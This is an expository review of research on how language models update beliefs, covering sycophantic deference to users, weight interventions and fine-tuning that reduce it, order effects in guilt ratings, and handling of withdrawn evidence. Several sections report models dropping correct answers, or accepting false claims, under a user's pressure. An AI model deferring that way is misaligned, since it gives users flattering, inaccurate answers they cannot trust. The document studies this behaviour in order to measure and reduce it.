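Suppose the model gives the contractor an 80% chance of being reliable, and the homeowner replies that she thinks he isn't. Suppose also that she is right 60% of the time on such yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, and that she formed her opinion independently of the references. She would then call 40% of reliable contractors unreliable, and 60% of unreliable ones, so her statement has a likelihood ratio of 2/3. The odds that he is reliable fall from 4 to 2.67, and the model should now answer 73%.

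A model that reverses itself and answers 20% has cut the odds from 4 to 1/4, which would be correct only if she were right 94% of the time. Stating her opinion three times doesn't make it stronger evidence, but a model that counted each statement as new evidence would lower its answer to 54%.

A user who names a specific alternative gives the model more information than one who only disagrees. Suppose a question has four options, and the model gives 80% to one and splits the rest equally. A user who is right 60% of the time, and whose mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options, picks a different one. The model should then lower its probability for its own answer to 65% and raise its probability for the user's from 7% to 24%.

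In some experiments, the advice comes with a stated accuracy, but in practice nobody knows how accurate a user is. It can also be unclear whether a message contains evidence. *Pander Score* (2026) has a model rate how strongly the writer of a prompt believes a claim, and separately judge whether the prompt introduces substantive new evidence. Someone who writes that the evidence for a flat earth is overwhelming expresses a strong belief without giving any evidence.

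### The same opinion from a user and from a stranger

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compare how models respond to the user's opinion and to someone else's, so they don't need to know how accurate the user is. They gave models a piece of evidence and asked for the probability of an outcome. The prompt either mentioned no one's opinion, said that a person with a common first name believed the outcome would happen, or said that the user believed it would. The questions were about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral, and whether behaviour was socially acceptable.

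Their descriptive measure is the change in log-odds from one condition to the next. The last column below gives the accuracy that would justify the total change on a yes-or-no question, assuming the log-odds use natural logarithms.

| Model | Shift for a stranger's opinion | Extra shift for the user's | Total shift | Accuracy that would justify the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 76% |
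| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 63% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 65% |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 54% |

The two parts don't add up exactly in every row. Most of the total shifts are no larger than a moderately well-informed person's opinion would justify, so they aren't clear signs of sycophancy. The extra shift for the user is better evidence of it, because nothing in the prompts suggests that the user knows more than the stranger. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift also occurred when the opinion was a stranger's, while the two small Llama models shifted only when the opinion was the user's.

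The total is also harder to interpret because adding an opinion changes the wording. Instead of being told to suppose that the evidence is true, the model reads that someone believes in the outcome because of the evidence, which may make the evidence seem less certain. The comparison between user and stranger doesn't have this problem, but it may understate deference, since a user who mentions only one friend's opinion may be hinting at their own.

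The normative measure tests whether the user's opinion moves the model away from Bayes' rule. Atwell and colleagues calculated a reference posterior from the model's own prior and likelihoods, then compared the model's error with and without the opinion. Suppose the reference posterior after the complaint about the contractor is 67%. A model that overreacts to the complaint and answers 50% might drop to 40% when the homeowner says she distrusts him, which increases its error from 17 points to 27. A model that underreacts and answers 76% might drop to 67%, which removes its error by accident.

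Sycophancy does more harm in models that already update too much. In GPT-4o-mini, the user's opinion raised the error by about 0.10 (on a scale from 0 to 1) where the model had over-updated and lowered it by about 0.10 where it had under-updated. Across all cases, the error fell by only 0.01. The increase is partly arithmetic, because an answer that is already too high moves further from the reference when it rises.

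The reference posterior also gives the user's opinion no weight. If the homeowner is right 60% of the time, a model should move from 80% to 73%, but this measure counts those 7 points as error. The measure therefore shows how far an opinion moves a model from what the other evidence implies, but not whether the move was justified.

### What calibration and fine-tuning achieved

Atwell and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by calibrating the models' priors to match how often the outcomes actually happen. Adjusting the priors alone made the answers less consistent with Bayes' rule, but multiplying the posterior odds by the same factor as the prior odds made them more consistent.

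For example, suppose a model gives contractors a 90% chance of being reliable when only 70% are, and lowers this to 82% after a complaint. Calibration corrects the prior to 70% by dividing its odds by 3.9, and dividing the posterior odds by the same number gives 54%. This shifts the prior, the posterior and the reference posterior by the same amount in log-odds, so the size of the update doesn't change. The error in percentage points can therefore fall without the model responding any better to evidence. Calibration also barely changed the descriptive scores. GPT-4o-mini's total went from 0.398 to 0.402.

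The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B in two ways. BayesSFT trained it to reproduce its most Bayesian answers under all three conditions, and BayesDPO trained it to prefer the more Bayesian of two answers. Both significantly reduced the Bayesian error.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Stranger's opinion | Extra for the user's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
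| BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |

BayesSFT nearly removed the extra weight the model gave the user's opinion, but the model began to follow strangers' opinions. When five answers to each question were averaged, BayesSFT raised the total shift from 0.51 to 0.77, while BayesDPO lowered it to 0.34. Because the training target does not depend on opinions, a model that learned it perfectly would ignore even a user who was nearly always right.

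### Removing the weights behind deference

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to claims in the prompt. They gave multiple-choice questions to four frontier models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and kept the questions the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer and varied who endorsed it.

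The models followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools more often than the user's opinion, and the user's opinion somewhat more often than an unnamed third party's. They also followed a source more often when it was described in the prompt as having a better track record. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's.

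A model that agrees in order to please the user should agree less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. This made little difference to how much they agreed, although separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

The researchers also tested whether models that resist users resist better evidence too. On half the questions, the model was initially wrong and the claim was correct. On the other half, the claim was false, so a model that accepted every correction and no false claim would adopt the claimed answer 50% of the time. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 must therefore have missed at least 46% of the credible sources' corrections, and Sonnet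 5 must have accepted at least 96% of their false claims.

Models may differ in this way simply because some are more confident in their answers. But prompts telling a model not to be overly agreeable, and changes to the internal activity of the open-weight models, also lowered both rates. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones.

To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers altered two older open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, without training them. They collected 512 examples per model in which it gave up a correct answer after a user suggested a wrong one or expressed doubt. For each of the model's weights w, the numbers that training sets, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the sycophantic reply:

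estimated increase in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions. Then they set the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest scores to zero, about one in ten million.

On new questions with the same kinds of user comment, Llama changed 37.5% of its answers instead of 57.4%, and Qwen 29.4% instead of 51.3%. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on general tests of knowledge, reading and coding stayed close to the original.

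The altered models also responded less to credible sources, although none of the examples used to choose the weights contained a credible source. The table shows how much the log-odds shifted towards the answer that someone asserted.

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Credible source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
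| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Credible source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

These figures come from the probabilities of single answer letters, which can be extreme, so the relative changes matter more than the absolute sizes. In Llama, the intervention reduced the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35% and the effect of a credible source's correction by 53%, so it removed more of the useful response than of the harmful one. It worked better in Qwen, where it removed 42% of the harmful response and 25% of the useful one.

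When the researchers chose 1,000 weights again using only claims from credible sources, 39% of Llama's and 30% of Qwen's were also in the original sycophancy set. Weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with that set by only about 1%. This is good evidence that sycophancy and responding to credible sources partly share a mechanism. But repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, so the two behaviours don't depend on exactly the same weights.

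The altered models had become less responsive to claims about the answer, but not to everything in their context. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before.

### Training a model to resist only weak claims

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found a similar trade-off when they trained models. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking dataset, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers under unsupported pressure fell by 33 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers after reading a relevant note fell by 54 points.

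Training on both goals together worked better. On three of four datasets, the same model became more resistant to pressure and more responsive to evidence. On questions about obscure people and things, the rate at which it gave in to pressure fell by 47 points, and the rate at which it corrected itself after reading a note rose by 14. Gemma-3-4B also improved on both goals on three datasets, Llama-3.2-3B on two and Qwen3-8B on one. The trade-off can therefore be avoided, even if the two behaviours share weights.

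A model can appear to be no longer sycophantic because it has become less responsive to everything. Suppose a model starts at a probability of 80% and moves one unit of log-odds too far whenever the homeowner disagrees, regardless of how accurate she is. One fix shrinks all its updates to a quarter of their size, and another removes only the extra unit.

| Homeowner's accuracy | Bayes' rule | Before repair | All responses cut to a quarter | Only the extra unit removed |
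|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 76% | 80% |
| 60% | 73% | 50% | 74% | 73% |
| 90% | 31% | 14% | 64% | 31% |

The first repair looks almost perfect at 60% accuracy. Only the last row shows that the model now ignores most of what a reliable person tells it. Researchers therefore need to vary the user's reliability, both when the model starts out right and when it starts out wrong, and compare the whole pattern of responses before and after the repair.

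### Whether reasoning separates the two

The best objection to Shapira and colleagues' conclusion is that their models had to answer with a single letter. The altered models couldn't reason about whether a claim was true, so a general tendency to change answers may have produced both behaviours. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used small open-weight models to test how much this restriction matters. The model answered a multiple-choice question, the user said the answer seemed wrong and asked if the model was sure, and the model wrote a reply before giving a final answer.

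| Model and longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

With longer replies, the models corrected many more wrong answers, while the share of right answers they abandoned changed much less. Evidence from the models' internal activity was consistent with this. Lee trained a classifier on that activity to predict which wrong answers the models would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers they would abandon, but with long replies it did not improve on predictions from the models' initial confidence alone.

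Whether a challenge raises overall accuracy also depends on how often the model was right initially. If c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, accuracy rises only if initial accuracy is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, this threshold is 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%. A model with the same two rates but an initial accuracy above 76% would become less accurate.

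However, the first answer came without any reasoning, so the gain may come from the chance to reason rather than from the challenge. A neutral request to answer again would test this. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) uses such a control in simulated medical conversations. Mistral-7B changed its leading diagnosis in 60% of conversations after a neutral follow-up, and the rate was at most 7 percentage points higher when the patient stated a belief. Without the control, nearly all of these changes would have looked like deference.

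Lee also didn't let the model reason in most of the attempts to reduce deference. In one of these, changing Qwen3-4B's internal activity stopped it from abandoning right answers but also cut the rate at which it corrected wrong ones from 13.8% to 1.5%. The objection is therefore plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it directly by zeroing the same weights as Shapira and colleagues did and letting the models reason before responding to users and to credible sources.

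### Keeping a right answer and accepting a better one

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities in 17 models with a "stick-or-switch" method. In one test, the model chose between the correct answer to a medical question and a wrong one. The user then suggested the other wrong answers one at a time, and the model could stick with its answer or switch.

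In another test, the model first had to reject a wrong answer by choosing "none of the above". The user then suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. These are the results on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams:

| Model | Accuracy with all options at once | Kept the right answer to the end | Accepted a right suggestion | Accepted a wrong suggestion |
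|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 93.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72.4% | 70.8% | 85.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 56.3% | 91.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70.2% | 5.9% | 47.7% | 49.2% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B accepted right suggestions about equally often, but Llama accepted wrong ones more than twice as often. A test that measured only how often models accept right suggestions would have missed this difference. GPT-5.2 did well on both measures, which suggests that a model can resist wrong suggestions and still accept right ones. On harder cases from medical journals, it still accepted 93% of right suggestions, but its acceptance of wrong ones rose to 20%.

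Across all 17 models, average accuracy on MedQA fell from 57.4% when they saw all the options at once to 41.0% when they saw them one by one. Without three Qwen3 models, the average drop is 7.5 points instead of 16.4. These three range from 8 to 32 billion parameters, yet they all kept the right answer about 6% of the time, which is roughly the chance of getting four heads in four coin tosses. They also accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, so their choices look unrelated to the questions.

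The suggestions came without evidence, and the prompt asked the model to consider an alternative without saying that the user believed it. The results therefore show how well the models used their own medical knowledge under repeated suggestions, not how much weight they gave a user's opinion. Even GPT-5.2 was less likely to keep its answer when that answer was not a diagnosis. It kept "none of the above" through every wrong suggestion in 69.5% of the MedQA cases, compared with 89.8% when its answer was the correct diagnosis.

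## Order, correction and withdrawal of evidence

Independent pieces of evidence should lead to the same credence in whatever order they arrive, because Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each piece's likelihood ratio, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose the homeowner's model starts from even odds and reads a reference with a likelihood ratio of 4 and a complaint with a ratio of 1/2. The odds go from 1 to 4 to 2 if it reads the reference first, or from 1 to 1/2 to 2 if it reads the complaint first, and its credence should be 67% either way.

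Related pieces of evidence should also have the same combined effect on the judgment in any order. If two complaints come from the same household, whichever the model reads second should add little. Order can legitimately matter when it carries information. For example, a new inspection may supersede an old one.

An order test also reveals something about the prior weight, even when nobody knows the likelihood ratios. Suppose a model applies Grether's equation after each item, with weight a on its previous log-odds and b on the evidence. If two items have log likelihood ratios x and y, the gap in log-odds between ending on y and ending on x is

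b × (1 − a) × (y − x)

The starting credence cancels out. If a is 1, the gap is 0 however badly the model misjudges the strength of evidence.

| Rule | a | b | Reference, then complaint | Complaint, then reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Overreaction | 1 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Half of the prior kept each time | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 74% |
| Replacement | 0 | 1 | 33% | 80% |
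| Entrenchment | 1.5 | 1 | 80% | 59% |

A model that loses part of its old judgment gives more weight to later evidence (a recency effect), while an entrenched model gives more weight to earlier evidence (a primacy effect). The overreacting model shows neither effect, so a model can pass an order test without updating correctly.

### The belief-adjustment model

The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published an influential account of order effects in people in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues describe it in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, people who judge after each piece of information anchor on their current position and then adjust it. In the averaging form of the model, the adjustment is

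new judgment = (1 − w) × old judgment + w × new item

Values and weights mean the same as in Anderson's averaging model, and w = 1 is replacement. With w = 0.5 and a start of 0.5, the same three items lead to very different results:

| Order of items | After one | After two | After three | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

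The last item has half the total weight, the one before it a quarter, and the first item an eighth. Both results are also far below the Bayesian answer.

Hogarth and Einhorn used another form for judgments of whether evidence supports or undermines a claim. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) summarises its contrast effect, in which the stronger the current belief, the more negative information lowers it and the less positive information raises it. In the simplest version, a supporting item moves the belief a fixed share of the way to 1, and an opposing item moves it a fixed share of the way to 0. If both shares are a half, a belief of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after a supporting item and then falls to 0.38 after an opposing one. In the reverse order, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.63.

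Under this form, order makes no difference when all the items point the same way. Two supporting items that each close half the remaining distance to 1 leave a quarter of it, whichever comes first. The contrast effect implies that the complaint about the contractor takes more points off a credence of 95% than off one of 50%, whereas under Bayes' rule it takes fewer.

The model's predictions for mixed evidence depend on when people give their judgment. If they judge after every item, the model predicts recency. If they judge once at the end of a short and simple series, it predicts primacy, because they take the first items as an anchor and make a single adjustment for the rest. For example, if someone anchors on the first of the three items above and gives half the weight to the average of the other two, they end at 0.73 when the strong items come first and at 0.55 when the weak one does.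 This is the reverse of the pattern when people judge after every item. Under the model, people work through complex evidence one item at a time even if they are asked for a judgment only at the end, so it predicts recency again. In long series, people become less responsive to each new item, which pushes the result towards primacy.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, by Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, reports much of this pattern in four experiments with auditors. Order had no significant effect when the evidence was all positive or all negative. With mixed evidence, order affected only step-by-step judgments in one experiment, while in another it also affected judgments made after seeing all the evidence. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value,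 and the effects persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

### Guilt ratings from GPT-4o and GPT-5.2

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested whether order and an intermediate judgment affect GPT-4o, from 2024, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. They used six real Polish criminal cases in simplified form. Each case stated the charges and then gave one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence, in either order. The model rated guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either once at the end or also after the first part. An earlier study had given the same cases to judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. These are the mean final ratings:

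| | Innocence last, one rating | Innocence last, two ratings | Guilt last, one rating | Guilt last, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models gave higher ratings when the incriminating part came last. Averaged over the two rating procedures, the difference was 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. The researchers assigned cases to the models at random, and some cases looked much worse for the defendant than others, so the mix of cases could explain a gap as small as the 0.23 points for GPT-5.2 with a single rating. But the order effect remained statistically clear in both models when the analysis accounted for differences between cases.

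Giving an intermediate rating made people respond more strongly to whichever part came last, which lowered their final rating in one order and raised it in the other. But it raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, by 0.7 and 1.3 points, and GPT-5.2's only when the incriminating part came last.

GPT-4o's final guilt rating rose most when the model had already given a rating after reading only the exonerating part. A tendency to stick to earlier answers doesn't explain this, because the first rating should then have held the final one down. The extra turn may itself have had an effect, and a run with a neutral acknowledgement in place of the first rating would test this.

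Bessis and colleagues also tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify the answer. Only the second instruction clearly reduced GPT-4o's order effect, by 0.32 points, or about a fifth, and none eliminated it. The models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show how much written reasoning would have helped.

### Early evidence and the Old Bailey trials

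Other models give early evidence more weight. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) put the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a series of ten and filled the other places with neutral text. In four of the model versions tested, including Qwen3 both with and without written reasoning, the evidence moved the model's belief further when it came first than on average in the later positions. Averaging each new item into the current judgment would produce the opposite, because the nine neutral items that followed would dilute the early evidence.

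Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) also report primacy in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They took criminal trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro split each trial into pieces of evidence and rate how strongly each piece supported or contradicted guilt. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then received the evidence over three rounds and chose to convict or acquit after each round. The prosecution order began with the evidence most favourable to conviction, and the defence order was the reverse.

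The probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a violation of Bayes' rule, but whether it is one depends on whether the weak evidence pointed towards guilt or innocence. They ranked items from most to least favourable to conviction, and trial records contain evidence for both sides. In one case, a woman accused a man of robbing her of a banknote, and a defence witness testified that the accuser had been drunk when she came before the magistrate. Such testimony would come late in that order and should lower the probability of guilt.

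A calculation shows how much of the pattern Bayes' rule can produce. Suppose a trial starts from even odds and has three independent items of evidence, whose likelihood ratios for guilt are 6, 2 and 1/4.

| Order | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | 86% | 92% | 75% |
| Defence | 20% | 33% | 75% |

The fall from 92% to 75% and the wide gap in round 1 are both correct. In the study, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of cases after round 1 of the prosecution order and 22% after round 1 of the defence order. These figures don't test for an order effect, because the model had seen different evidence in each order. Only round 3 tests for one, because by then the model has seen all the evidence in both orders. Cheng and colleagues report higher conviction rates in the prosecution order for all the models, even when they told the models to follow Bayes' rule. This difference is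 an order effect only to the extent that it remains in round 3.

The researchers' suggestion that models discount weak evidence against an earlier commitment also fits poorly with the sharp fall, because a model that discounted such evidence should barely change its verdict. If the late evidence weakly supported guilt, a sharp fall would be an error, since even weak support should raise the probability a little. To test whether models make this error, the researchers could run the same trials using only incriminating evidence, strongest first.

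### Why withdrawal is harder

Withdrawal is a hard test of integration because the model must undo one item's contribution and keep the rest. Suppose the homeowner's model starts from even odds and reads two independent references, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. Its probability rises to 80%. The homeowner then finds that one reference was about a different contractor. The model should divide its odds by 2 and answer 67%. If it ignores the withdrawal, it stays at 80%, and if it discards everything, it returns to 50%.

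The model also returns to 50% if it treats the withdrawn reference as a complaint. That would be a mistake, because losing a reason to believe a claim isn't a reason to believe its opposite. In belief revision logic, this is confusing contraction with revision. A single answer of 50% doesn't show whether the model made this mistake or replaced its judgment wholesale.

A model can undo an item's contribution only if it can determine what that contribution was. An agent that replaced its judgment at every step has no earlier judgment to return to. An agent that averages would have to remove less for an old item than for a recent one, because every later item has reduced the old one's weight. Withdrawal is also harder for a language model because the withdrawn text and the 80% estimate derived from it both remain in the conversation.

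A tester can get a reference answer by deleting the withdrawn item and asking again in a fresh context. The model's answer after the withdrawal should match this reference, unless the withdrawal is itself evidence. For example, a customer might withdraw a complaint because the contractor threatened him.

### BeliefTrack

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* uses sets of hypotheses instead of probabilities, so that there is one correct answer after every message. In its benchmark, BeliefTrack, a belief state is the set of hypotheses still consistent with all the evidence. The model must list the whole set at each turn, and a program checks it.

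In one task, a host gives three numbers, says whether they fit a hidden rule, and asks which candidate rules are still possible. In the other, the model reads measurements from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. In a small example of the first task, the three candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is above 10, and that their range is at most 5.

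| Message | Surviving rules |
|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) fits | Ascending, sum above 10, range at most 5 |
| (3, 8, 1) does not fit | Ascending, range at most 5 |
| (−1, 7, 8) fits | Ascending |
| Correction: (−1, 7, 8) does not fit | Range at most 5 |

The correction removes the only surviving rule and restores one that the model had excluded. A model that stored only its current set of rules couldn't restore the excluded one, because that requires working out the set again from the evidence, without the faulty record.

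BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure. In a Failed Stay, the new evidence is redundant but the model gives the wrong set. In a Failed Update, it gives the wrong set after a correction. In a Failed Isolation, it succeeds on the evidence alone but fails when the messages also contain irrelevant comments, such as praise for a wrong hypothesis, a confident assertion that it is correct, or a warning that time is short.

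Qwen2.5-7B failed 97% to 99% of the tests of every kind. The newer Qwen3.5-9B did better, as this table of failure rates shows:

| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: Stay | Rules: Update | Rules: Isolation | Circuits: Stay | Circuits: Update | Circuits: Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Detailed instructions | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 64% | 81% |
| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
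| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

The scoring is strict. The researchers ran each test three times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. A set with one extra hypothesis counted as wrong, just as an empty set did. If errors were independent between runs, a failure rate of 47% would mean that about 19% of single runs failed. Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot with 135 rule problems and irrelevant comments, where the error rates of Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 ranged from 20% to 47%.

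Simple stubbornness doesn't seem to explain these failures, because a model that never changed its set of hypotheses would pass every Stay test in which it had already found the right set. Replacement could produce both Stay and Update failures, since a model that judged by the newest evidence alone would bring back hypotheses that older evidence had excluded. The failure rates can't show how often this happened. Finding out would require checking whether the wrong sets match the hypotheses that the latest message alone leaves possible.

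One of the published examples shows a different error, in which the model went back to the evidence, as it should, but made a mistake in the logic. It had correctly found that the rule was "a mountain or a valley", meaning that the middle number is either the highest or the lowest. It then rechecked the triple (9, −3, −6), which the host had said did not fit. The triple is neither a mountain nor a valley, so the host's answer agrees with the rule, but the model treated it as a contradiction, eliminated the rule and ended with an empty set.

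The models made more Stay errors as redundant messages accumulated, and more Update errors when a correction came long after the record it corrected. Of the irrelevant comments, confident assertions were the most harmful.

The detailed instructions were to list the valid evidence, ignore comments, recheck every candidate and restore any that a correction had made possible again. They cut Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on redundant circuit readings from 99% to 48%, but in most cases they had little effect. They slightly raised four of Qwen3.5-9B's six failure rates.

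### What training changed

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better ones more likely, worked much better. The researchers rewarded each answer by its overlap with the correct set:

reward = hypotheses in both sets / hypotheses in either set

If the correct set has two rules and the model lists those two and one more, its reward is 2/3. This worked better than rewarding only perfect answers, probably because it gave the model credit for getting close. Training reduced failure rates by 71% on average, without much effect on general tests of mathematics and knowledge.

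The rules and faults in the tests did not appear in the training data, so the models hadn't memorised the answers. The improvement also carried over from one task to the other. Training on rules alone cut Qwen3.5-9B's Update failures on circuits from 63% to 21%. Isolation failures also fell, even though the training included no irrelevant comments. Those figures come from only 43 test cases per task.

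The tasks are very similar, since both require the model to eliminate candidates from a list using a record of observations. In both, every comment outside that record counts as noise. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to ignore such comments could become less responsive to legitimate feedback, and BeliefTrack wouldn't detect this.

The researchers seem to have partly reproduced the effect of the training in the untrained model. They measured the average difference in internal activity between the trained and untrained models just before the answer, then added it to the untrained model's activity. This reduced failures on the rule task by 49% to 92%, but they had chosen the settings using the same examples. With those settings unchanged, failures on circuits fell by 13% to 24%, which is the better estimate of how well the method generalises.

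### Withdrawn support with other support remaining

A conclusion can remain correct after its main supporting evidence is withdrawn. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* tests how ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters handle such withdrawals. In its simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement about priority. If B also has the highest score, B is still correct. Otherwise, the answer should change.

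The other tasks are tracking events in short stories (bAbI) and drawing logical conclusions (FOLIO and ProofWriter). The table gives average accuracy with and without brief reasoning after the withdrawal.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Same, with reasoning | Answer should change | Same, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 47% | 75% | 93% | 92% |
| bAbI | 76% | 65% | 80% | 56% | 80% |
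| FOLIO | 63% | 31% | 54% | 81% | 81% |
| ProofWriter | 53% | 29% | 41% | 42% | 58% |

The priority task gives the clearest result, because the models almost never got the first answer wrong. Without reasoning, they gave up a correct answer more than half the time. But in 93% of the cases where the answer should change, they used the old scores to find the right candidate, so they hadn't discarded the old evidence wholesale. If the models treated B's loss of priority as a reason against B, that would explain both figures better. A model that always excluded B would be right whenever the answer should change and wrong whenever it should stay. Qwen3-14B came close, with 100% correct in the first case and 17% in the second. In some of their written reasoning, the models excluded B and compared only the other two candidates.

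Model size doesn't explain the error. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B kept 91% of the answers it should have kept and was right in 97% of the cases where its answer should have changed. On the logic tasks, many models were wrong before any evidence was withdrawn, so low accuracy afterwards is only partly a failure to handle withdrawal.

As with BeliefTrack, instructions helped much less than training. The researchers tested instructions on five of the models, without reasoning. In cases where the answer should stay the same, telling the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by 3 points on average, compared with 1 point for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of the same task raised it by 32 to 53 points across tasks.

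But the improvement transferred poorly to other tasks. Models trained on the priority task gained only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks when the answer should stay the same, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 16% to 6% on FOLIO. BeliefTrack's training may have transferred better because its tasks were more similar, or because it rewarded answers that the model generated itself. Training one model by both methods on the same examples would help separate these explanations.

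Withdrawals can also accumulate over a conversation. In *ReviseQA*, Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona added or removed facts and rules at each turn and found that models often failed to stay logically consistent. In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) made one small edit to the premises of a logic problem and asked whether the conclusion still held. The small model Qwen3-1.7B got 67% of the original problems right but only 47% of the revised ones. It kept its old answer in 60% of the cases where the answer should have changed, which is the opposite of the usual error on the priority task. However, Dhanda tested this model on only 30 problems.

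## Updating in agents that work over many steps

In an agent, a language model chooses an action, such as a search or an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next action, often over many rounds. A wrong belief can do more harm in an agent than in a single answer because it affects which evidence the agent sees next.

Suppose a housing company's agent assigns repair jobs. It starts with an 80% estimate that a contractor is reliable and permanently stops hiring him if that estimate falls below 50%. Customers complain after 10% of jobs by reliable contractors and 20% of jobs by others, so each complaint halves the odds that he is reliable, and each job without a complaint multiplies them by 1.125 (0.9/0.8). Over twelve jobs, a Bayesian agent would drop a reliable contractor in 5% of cases. An agent that judged him only by the latest job would drop him at the first complaint, which would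 happen to 72% of reliable contractors over the same twelve jobs.

The replacing agent would also catch more of the unreliable contractors, 93% compared with 27% for the Bayesian agent. But four in five contractors are reliable, and the replacing agent would wrongly flag most of them. It would therefore make the wrong decision 59% of the time, compared with 18% for the Bayesian agent.

If an agent wrongly drops a reliable contractor, it stops receiving evidence about him, so later evidence can't correct the mistake. If it wrongly keeps an unreliable one, each new job gives it another chance to notice the mistake. Errors therefore last longer when they stop the agent from gathering more evidence.
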